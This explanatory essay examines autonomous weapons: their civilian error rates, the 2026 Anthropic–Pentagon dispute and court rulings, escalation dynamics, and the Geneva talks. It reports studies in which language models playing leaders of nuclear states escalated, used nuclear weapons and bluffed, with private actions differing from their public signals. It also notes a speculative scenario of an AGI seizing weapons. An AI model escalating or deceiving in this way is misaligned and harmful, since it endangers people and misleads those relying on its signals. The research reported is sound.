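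A person who checked each flag could prevent many of these deaths. At ten seconds each, 194 checks take about half an hour, and an army in a hurry may not want to wait. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) warns that the human role is already shrinking to pressing a "go" button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why. The same arithmetic applies to soldiers, so the example doesn't prove that they would do better than the drone.

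### Unfamiliar conditions and deliberate tricks

The 1% is also an average over the conditions in which the developers tested the software. Smoke, snow or unfamiliar clothing could raise it, much as a lower fridge shelf disrupted the robot that cooked bacon. If it rose to 5%, the drone would flag 495 civilians in the same town but still only 95 combatants.

An enemy will look for such weaknesses. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers got a model to read a stop sign as a yield sign by changing the picture too slightly for people to notice. The plastic sheeting around propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia is a cruder attempt to fool recognition software. These tricks can protect people, but they could also endanger them, for example if someone made a school bus look like a troop carrier to the software. Every copy of a program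 has the same weakness, so a trick that fools one drone will fool the whole fleet, whereas soldiers seldom all make the same mistake at once.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a dispute over the reliability of AI in weapons. The department had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Anthropic would not permit Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

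Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, thought Anthropic's terms were too restrictive. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* summarises his account of the talks, which he gave on a podcast. He said he had presented Anthropic with scenarios, such as a drone swarm or a Chinese hypersonic missile that left 90 seconds to respond, and the company had offered an exception for each. He replied that he couldn't predict every use of AI over the next 20 years, and the Pentagon began to insist on "all lawful use". Anthropic disputes parts of this account.

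Dario Amodei said in a public statement that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement that trained soldiers do. But he called the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but said it had not accepted. He therefore objected to relying on the models of early 2026 without safeguards that didn't yet exist.

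Michael's best examples involve few civilians. An interceptor in space, as he put it, only has to hit "something that's trying to get you", and a laser guarding a base full of sleeping soldiers shoots at drones. A false alarm there would usually do much less harm than one in a town. Amodei's argument is stronger for weapons that have to pick out particular people from a crowd. Both men could be right about the cases they had in mind, but "all lawful use" covers both kinds of weapon. The high failure rate of early-2026 agents on structured benchmarks supports some caution, though those benchmarks don't involve choosing targets and the models have improved since.

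On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, Michael said. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the two cases have had conflicting results.

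In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation provisionally in March and permanently on 27 August. She ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had argued that the company might keep secret access to Claude inside military systems. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Lin found that Anthropic had no such access and that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also noted that Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel the company to supply the Pentagon days before he called it a danger.

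The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on the second designation. In April it declined to suspend the measure during an active military conflict. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor were reason enough to exclude it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The same two upheld the designation on 25 September. They reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions,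 but held that the law applies to a supplier's conduct regardless of its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Amodei and the Pentagon both complained that Claude is unreliable, but Amodei feared that it would attack the wrong target, while the Pentagon feared that it would refuse to attack the right one. Better AI would reduce the first problem but not the second, which comes from a deliberate choice by the developer.

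The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but doesn't bar it from the rest of the government. Officials already planned to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely.

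Michael repeated that day that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. In the interview, which Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces, he said the company's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is broader than the two exclusions the courts describe. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts do not allow its technology to be used "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is unclear how that limit fits with "all lawful use". If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon may have objected less to the limit itself than to a supplier that could enforce it.

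### Escalation at machine speed

Even accurate weapons could do great harm when they respond to one another. Whittlestone and Clarke compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs caused a trillion-dollar fall in share prices in about 36 minutes. Authorities can impose safeguards on financial markets, but no higher authority can do so for two countries at war.

Suppose that two armies each program their defences to answer any attack with one and a half times as many drones, within ten seconds. One side's sensors mistake a flare for a drone. After ten replies, the latest wave contains

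$$1.5^{10}\approx58\ \text{drones}$$

and less than two minutes have passed. If an officer took ten minutes to approve each reply, the same ten steps would take more than an hour and a half, long enough for somebody to ring the other side. If each reply were smaller than the attack it answered, the exchange would die out by itself. Better sensors would make the first mistake rarer, but once the exchange has started, its course depends on the rules and the speed.

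### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Several researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see whether they escalate. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two early studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues gave a US–China crisis scenario to both models and national-security experts, and found that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

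Payne's own experiment used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a nuclear superpower in six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. The two countries loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers, one with better technology and the other with stronger conventional forces. In some games an alliance was at stake, and in others a scarce resource or the survival of the regime.

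On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described in words, with no numbers ranking their severity. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the software imitated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more violent one, and notified only the side whose action it had changed.

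The models used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%), according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), a summary by Payne's university, King's College London, instead reports threats in 95% of games. Payne's own blog, as quoted in Belshaw's *It's so over*, supports the claim of actual use. It states that models deployed battlefield nuclear weapons in almost all games and threatened to use strategic ones, the kind that destroy cities, in three quarters. Strategic attacks did happen but were rare. Threats provoked a stronger response more often than they made the opponent comply. No model gave way or withdrew, though models sometimes reduced the violence.

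These rates are poor estimates of what would happen in a real crisis. The study included only 21 games, and Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that it had not been peer reviewed. Every game ended with a winner, 86% of them by knockout, which may have encouraged the models to play for victory. Accidents could only make a game more violent. The players had no real cities to lose, and a language model may draw on thrillers and strategy textbooks when playing a leader in a nuclear standoff. Payne didn't have people play the same games, though he writes that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning.

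The games are better evidence of how easily the models' behaviour changes. Against its rivals, Claude won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none of the games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. One model seemed passive until it faced defeat at a deadline, and then was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. An officer who had tested it only in exercises without deadlines would have misjudged its advice.

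The models predicted their opponents' moves, bluffed, and reasoned about how the other side would read their signals, so their escalation did not come from failing to understand the game. When both sides' signals were highly credible, conflict accelerated. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that strategic ability doesn't bring restraint, so we shouldn't expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

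### Wars that cost fewer soldiers

Simmons-Edler and colleagues make their case on an assumption that favours the weapons. They suppose that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than soldiers would. They think that the weapons would still make the world more dangerous, by the following steps:

1. Governments hesitate to start wars partly because their own soldiers die and voters object.
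2. Machines that replace soldiers reduce those deaths.
3. Starting or widening a war therefore becomes politically easier.
4. The better the machines, the more soldiers they can replace, so the effect grows with ability.

They expect strong countries to invade or intervene in weak ones more often. The weaker side could no longer deter an attack by killing soldiers, so it might turn to terrorism or assassination. They also expect more small clashes between equally strong countries, and any of these clashes could grow. War crimes would also be easier to hide with fewer soldiers and reporters present. They recommend keeping a substantial human presence on the battlefield and having machines work alongside soldiers.

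The argument has to be about totals, because safer wars could outweigh more frequent ones. If the weapons reduce deaths per war by a share $r$, total deaths rise only when the number of wars grows by more than a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-r}$$

If deaths per war fell by half, the number of wars would have to more than double for total deaths to rise. If deaths per war fell by 90%, it would have to increase more than tenfold. Nobody has a good estimate of how many extra wars there would be, so total deaths could rise, but the argument doesn't show that they would.

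Using machines can also make it easier for leaders to back down. When Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike because, he said, killing about 150 people would be out of proportion. He might have found that harder if a pilot had died. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* makes a weaker argument, that reckless leaders started ruinous wars long before such weapons existed. That is true, but it doesn't show that leaders wouldn't start wars more often if fewer of their own soldiers were at risk. The third step seems plausible, at least for a strong country that attacks a weak one.

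### Mass attacks by small groups

Whittlestone and Clarke, citing Kallenborn, argue that there is a strong case for counting armed, fully autonomous drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction. They add that such swarms would be safer to transport and harder to detect than most others.

Autonomy matters because it removes the need for people. A thousand remotely piloted drones in the air at once need about a thousand pilots, and a group that large is likely to include an informer. As an illustration, if each member independently had a 1% chance of giving the plan away, a group of ten would keep the secret about 90% of the time, and a group of a thousand about once in 23,000 attempts. A conspiracy that needs only ten people is therefore much harder to stop.

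The group would still have to buy, arm, store and launch a thousand drones, and the police may notice someone who acquires that much explosive. Defenders can also shoot at drones or put up nets, but jamming won't stop a drone that doesn't use a radio link. According to Quillette, Paul Scharre, a leading writer on autonomous weapons, dismissed as propaganda a campaign film in which tiny drones massacre students. His criticism of the film is fair, because an imagined scene isn't evidence of what a small group could do.

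AI's missing abilities give little protection against an indiscriminate attack. A group that wants to kill anyone in a stadium doesn't need drones that can recognise a civilian. Better recognition would also let it kill selected people, such as everyone whose face is on a list. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found at least 14 loitering munitions whose specifications suggested they could already track or kill individuals. Specifications often exaggerate what a weapon can do, but in attacks on selected people, greater accuracy increases the harm.

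### Armed force without soldiers' consent

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their violence. In August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. A leader with machines that obey every order would not face such a refusal. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that weapons able to replace "boots on the ground" threaten representative government unless safeguards prevent them from being sabotaged or used for tyranny.

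Today's machines are far from able to hold a city alone. An occupying force has to search buildings, guard prisoners, repair its equipment and deal with residents who obstruct it. These jobs require physical versatility and long stretches of unsupervised work, and AI is still weak at both. A leader therefore still depends on thousands of people, even if fewer of them carry rifles. Firing on a crowd takes much less ability than holding a city, so part of the danger would come before machines could hold one alone.

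A developer could program the machines to refuse some orders. But the September ruling treated a model's built-in refusals as a risk to national security, and an army that controls its own software could remove them. Built-in refusals would also leave the decision to fewer people. Each soldier can refuse an order as a matter of conscience, while the few people who write a model's restrictions decide for every copy of it. Those restrictions might stop a tyrant, or they might give a company a veto over an elected government.

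### The humanitarian case for better weapons

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the people now making these decisions do a great deal of harm, because soldiers panic, tire and take revenge. A Quillette article cites Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which was destroyed over Ukraine in 2014 by a missile from a human-controlled launcher. The article claims that a modern autonomous system could have identified the airliner in 50 milliseconds by querying its transponder. Arkin has also argued that a robot doesn't need to shoot first to save its own life, so it could wait until it was sure.

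Arkin's point is strong, since fear explains many wrongful shootings. But it depends more on the machines being expendable than on their being autonomous, because a remotely controlled robot can wait just as well before firing.

The MH17 example is less convincing, partly because an automatic query can fail. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile, and the battery's crew fired and killed both airmen. Investigators thought the aircraft's identification system had probably failed. A human crew can also use a transponder check, and Walsh's proposal, in which software can only call off an attack, would provide most of the same benefit.

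The Quillette article is weakest on judgement. It suggests that a look-up table matching each target to a suitable weapon can solve most problems of proportionality, the duty not to cause excessive harm to civilians. But a table that assigns an anti-tank missile to a tank doesn't settle whether destroying the tank is worth the lives in a kindergarten beside it. The article says only that such problems don't seem impossible. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that these weapons would have difficulty telling civilians from combatants because they miss subtle clues to people's intentions. It also argues that the weapons' opacity would make it hard to hold anyone responsible. The Quillette article would hold the commander responsible, or whoever approved the weapon's settings, which is workable when the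 error was foreseeable but much harder when the software fails in a way nobody had seen before.

Both sides of the debate over whether autonomous weapons would reduce civilian harm rely mostly on predictions. Waymo's crash rates show that a machine can be safer than people at a dangerous task in a restricted setting, so the humanitarian case for these weapons has some basis. But the evidence for Waymo's safety comes from tens of millions of miles of driving and compulsory crash reports. A comparable test of a weapon would give soldiers and software the same scenes, including surrenders and deliberate tricks, and count the civilians each would have shot. A commander who wanted to kill civilians could still use a weapon that passed, by setting its targeting criteria to include them.

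### What changes as the gap closes

| Harm | As AI improves | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Killing civilians by mistake | Falls per attack | Better recognition of people and their intentions |
| Failure under tricks or new conditions | Falls, probably unevenly | Better generalisation, but enemies adapt |
| Escalation between fast systems | Changes little | Depends mostly on rules and speed |
| Indiscriminate attacks by small groups | Changes little | The attackers don't need to tell people apart |
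| Killing selected groups of people | Grows | Better recognition finds more of them |
| Wars that are politically cheap | Grows | Machines replace more soldiers |
| Rule by force without soldiers' consent | Grows | Machines take over more of the work |

Defenders of the weapons mainly hope for the effect in the first row, which holds only for armies that try to spare civilians. Even then, a weapon with a lower error rate per attack can cause more deaths in total if it is used more often. If the drone in the invented town wrongly flagged 0.1% of civilians instead of 1%, each search would endanger about 10 of them instead of 99. But if the army trusted the drone enough to run twenty times as many searches, it would endanger about twice as many civilians in total, assuming the searches covered similar towns. The army would probably use the drone at least somewhat more, because armies buy more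 of a weapon that works.

AI will gain some of its missing abilities before others. Cheap drones can already navigate and strike without a pilot, but recognising a surrender or a trick remains difficult for them. If armies deploy such drones in large numbers before the software can make those judgements, mistaken killings could rise for years before better recognition brings them down.

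## How governments use claims about AI's limits

Governments that want rules for autonomous weapons must first decide which machines the rules cover. Some define these weapons by what they do, others by how closely they resemble a human mind. If a weapon counts as autonomous only when it has near-human understanding, a government can point out that AI is far from human ability and conclude that there is nothing to regulate yet.

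### Three definitions applied to one weapon

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, from 2012, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that someone is watching and could override. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, says these weapons are commonly described in nearly the same words. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the department revised the directive in January 2023, partly because of advances in technology, but left its core unchanged.

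Britain's Ministry of Defence defined autonomy much more strictly in its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft. To count as autonomous, a system had to understand "higher-level intent" and choose its own way of carrying it out. A machine that followed preset rules in response to its sensors was only "automated". The ministry added that fully autonomous weapons, in this sense, did not exist and were unlikely in the near future.

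In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, China gave five characteristics of an autonomous weapon. The weapon is lethal, works without human control throughout its task, can't be stopped once started, and kills regardless of conditions and targets. It also learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond human expectations.

The three definitions give different results for a loitering munition that finds radars by itself, such as the Harpy.

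| | United States | Britain, 2017 | China, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Selects and engages targets without further intervention | Understands higher-level intent | Has all five characteristics |
| Verdict on the munition | Autonomous | Automated | Outside the definition |
| Reason | Nobody picks the particular radar | It follows preset rules | It attacks only radars and doesn't learn |
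| Intelligence a weapon needs to qualify | Very little | Something like a junior officer's | Learning that goes beyond its design |

The American definition at least applies to weapons that exist, but it is unclear in some cases. If an operator knows of a particular radar and launches the same munition at it, the directive would treat the munition as semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

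China's definition covers almost no weapons an army would want. Existing law already forbids attacks that don't distinguish between soldiers and civilians, and commanders have little use for a weapon that nobody can stop. Even Astra might not meet the definition's learning requirement, since its weights stay fixed while it works. China therefore gave up very little when it supported a ban on the use of such weapons in 2018. In 2022 it used a similar list to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and put the rest in a separate, acceptable class.

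The British test has the opposite problem, because AI may be getting closer to meeting it. In 2017 a machine that understood a commander's intent seemed a long way off. A frontier model can now read an order to keep a bridge open until dusk and propose several ways of doing so. Philosophers disagree about whether that amounts to understanding, and a weapons inspector would have to apply the test before they settle the question.

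The definition also affects whether people report that autonomous weapons are already in use. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* relayed a news agency's report that experts saw no evidence of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. Two months earlier, Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) had referred to growing reports that autonomous weapons were already on the battlefield. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about definition, since the first claim covers only "fully" autonomous weapons.

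### The House of Lords and the British definition

In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI said Britain's definition of autonomous weapons was clearly out of step with those of most other governments. The committee thought this made it harder for Britain to take part in international talks, and asked the Ministry of Defence to align the definition with other countries' by the end of the year. The ministry replied that it had no plans to change the definition.

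Another Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, returned to the subject in 2023. By then the government said it had no operative definition of an autonomous weapon. In its report, *Proceed with Caution*, the committee said it was surprised by this and proposed a definition based on function, close to the American one. The government declined to adopt it, arguing that a narrow definition could soon be out of date in such a fast-moving field and could hinder international discussions.

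That objection is fair against the 2017 definition, which depended on a mental ability that AI might or might not acquire, but it is much weaker against a definition based on what a weapon does. For example, the core of the American directive lasted from 2012 to 2023 without major changes, while AI went from struggling to label photographs to writing essays. The directive's wording also fits a weapon from the 1980s.

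Walsh told the 2023 inquiry that worrying about definitions was a distraction and that he wanted regulation to go ahead without a definition. He pointed out that UN treaties on nuclear weapons never define them. He expected governments to reach an informal understanding in the same way, which would probably allow fire-and-forget missiles such as the RAF's Brimstone and rule out weapons that act on their own for minutes, hours or days.

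The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited because a nuclear bomb is easy to tell from a conventional one, while two drones may differ only in their software. A limit based on time would also cover the Harpy, which can circle for hours but attacks only radars. It might not cover a drone that finds and kills a person within thirty seconds of launch.

### American policy in 2026

American documents from 2026 cite AI's progress more than its limits. In June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires a yearly review "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". The update was due in early September, but no new version had appeared by the end of that month, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Russian by RTVI. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s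 AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the existing directive has no specific testing protocols for AI.

The Pentagon had already revised its guidance on choosing targets in April, without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes its prediction that fast-moving wars and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The guidance also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself, but that describes current systems and doesn't contradict the prediction. The argument for full autonomy is based on speed, so an army that accepts it could adopt machines with worse judgment than its officers because the machines are faster.

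Officials can also exaggerate what AI contributes. When Defense Secretary Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, he listed "superintelligence" among the causes of the spread of cheap, precise weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Drones spread in Ukraine without anything like superintelligence.

The United States has reportedly resisted international requirements similar to its own standards for military AI. Its June memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. In early September, as government experts in Geneva were finishing a draft of possible international rules on autonomous weapons, American and Russian diplomats spent about the last 15 hours cutting it back, three people familiar with the closed talks told The Washington Post. According to RTVI,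 they removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, and that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike. The State Department, Russia's foreign ministry and the UN did not respond to the newspaper.

If the account is right, the United States accepts that unreliable AI is dangerous but doesn't want other countries to judge whether its weapons are reliable enough. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist" scheme for controlling AI. It had also voted against a UN resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

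### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The draft went to a conference held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. The 128 countries there belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They review the treaty every five years, and any one of them can block a decision.

Countries at the UN talks in Geneva agreed to spend two more years developing an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. A group of government experts will write it and recommend what legal force it should have, so it could become a binding protocol or remain advice. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that they chose the word "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate". The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward, in a statement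 reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). According to Anews, the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted it as a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are defensible, since the countries had talked for more than ten years without agreeing to draft anything, and they still haven't agreed to be bound by the instrument.

In a working paper of 4 November, the United States proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding text, according to press reports summarised in Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*. It holds that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. Before the September agreement, Le Poidevin of Reuters reported that Russia, India and Turkey shared this position and that Washington had formally approached at least six countries for support.

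Russia and Israel also opposed binding rules, and Russia used procedure to slow the conference. On the first day it blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end, a demand no other country supported. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians were filibustering while the Americans looked for a compromise.

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a treaty. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. A month earlier, 163 countries had voted in a UN committee for a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument, though votes there don't commit countries to what a resolution says. NPR listed France and Germany among the countries seeking a strict timetable for binding rules, but The Guardian listed them among those that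 preferred a non-binding agreement.

The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Part of its case depends on AI's limits. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that the technology does not understand context as people do, which makes mistaken attacks very likely. She also told Al Jazeera that an algorithm should not determine who lives and who dies, an objection that would apply even if the algorithm made no mistakes.

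### The case for waiting

Russia stated the case for delay most openly in a 2017 paper for the UN talks. It argued that the lack of working examples was the main problem in the discussion, and that such weapons were too poorly understood to justify a preventive ban. In 2018 the United States argued that smarter weapons might spare civilians, and that governments should therefore encourage the technology rather than stigmatise it.

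*Lethal Autonomous Weapons 101*, by Sexton and Carneal, argues that a rule requiring a person to fire every weapon would not work for the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Human review does not guarantee a better result either. In 1988, for example, an American warship's crew using the Aegis combat system shot down an Iranian airliner. Sexton and Carneal regard an AGI that seizes weapons as highly speculative, but too grave to dismiss. They favour limited agreements, such as special precautions in towns, and do not conclude that governments should wait.

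The argument for waiting depends on the assumption that the danger comes from abilities AI doesn't yet have, which would make the danger as uncertain as AI's progress. That assumption is wrong for weapons that need only narrow abilities. Nine years after Russia complained about the lack of working examples of autonomous weapons, investigators in Zaporizhzhia recovered computers from what appear to have been Russian autonomous weapons.

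Governments don't need to know how AI will develop before they write a rule on autonomous weapons. The United States has had one for its own forces since 2012, and the yearly review Trump ordered is a sensible way to keep it current. The argument for waiting is stronger against a permanent ban on every autonomous weapon. Nobody knows whether software will eventually spare more civilians than soldiers do, and if it does, such a ban could lead to more deaths.

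### The case for acting early

Campaigners answer that the weapons will spread while governments talk. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that some autonomous weapons are already easy to buy or even build, as Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports. The UN human rights office warned before the conference that weapons that target people could reach armed groups and criminals unless governments prohibit them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers set a precedent for acting early by banning them before armies had widely adopted them.

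When campaigners argue that machines understand context poorly, they assume that this will remain true. If software learned to recognise surrender better than a frightened soldier does, they would lose one of their best reasons for banning autonomous weapons that target people. A ban on unpredictable weapons would be easier to justify as AI improves, because it would no longer cover a weapon that had become predictable.

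They also assume that a treaty would slow the spread of autonomous weapons. It might restrain manufacturers and exporters, but it would not stop an armed group from putting a commercial computer in a drone, and inspectors would struggle to prove what the software did. The main producers may also not join. China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain in February 2026, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

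The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines gives some idea of what to expect. Its supporters wrote it outside the 1980 convention because consensus there had produced only weak rules. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet the trade in mines nearly stopped. In 2025 the Baltic states, Finland and Poland, all fearing Russia, announced they were leaving. So a treaty without the great powers can do a lot of good, but countries may abandon it when they expect a war.

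### What uncertainty implies

Both sides treat uncertainty about AI as support for their own conclusion. Let $p$ be the chance that autonomous weapons would soon spare more civilians than soldiers do. Suppose a restriction would cost $B$ lives in that case and save $H$ lives otherwise. It saves lives on balance if

$$(1-p)H>pB$$

If $p$ is 50%, the restriction is worthwhile whenever $H$ is larger than $B$. If $p$ is 80%, $H$ has to be more than four times $B$. Uncertainty about $p$ therefore doesn't justify either waiting or acting until someone has compared the two possible mistakes.

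The choice between restricting autonomous weapons early and waiting depends largely on which mistake governments could undo. They can relax a rule that proves too strict, but they can't recall software that armed groups have already copied, which favours acting early. However, in a forum that needs consensus, a single country could also block others from relaxing a rule, so a restriction based on AI's present weaknesses should have a review or expiry date from the start.

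The limits of current AI are also a reason for narrow rules rather than a ban on all autonomous weapons. Walsh suggested to the Lords that agreement might be easiest on weapons that target people and on autonomous nuclear weapons. A restriction on weapons that target people would not affect the Phalanx or the Harpy, but it would cover the drones for which poor recognition of people is most dangerous.
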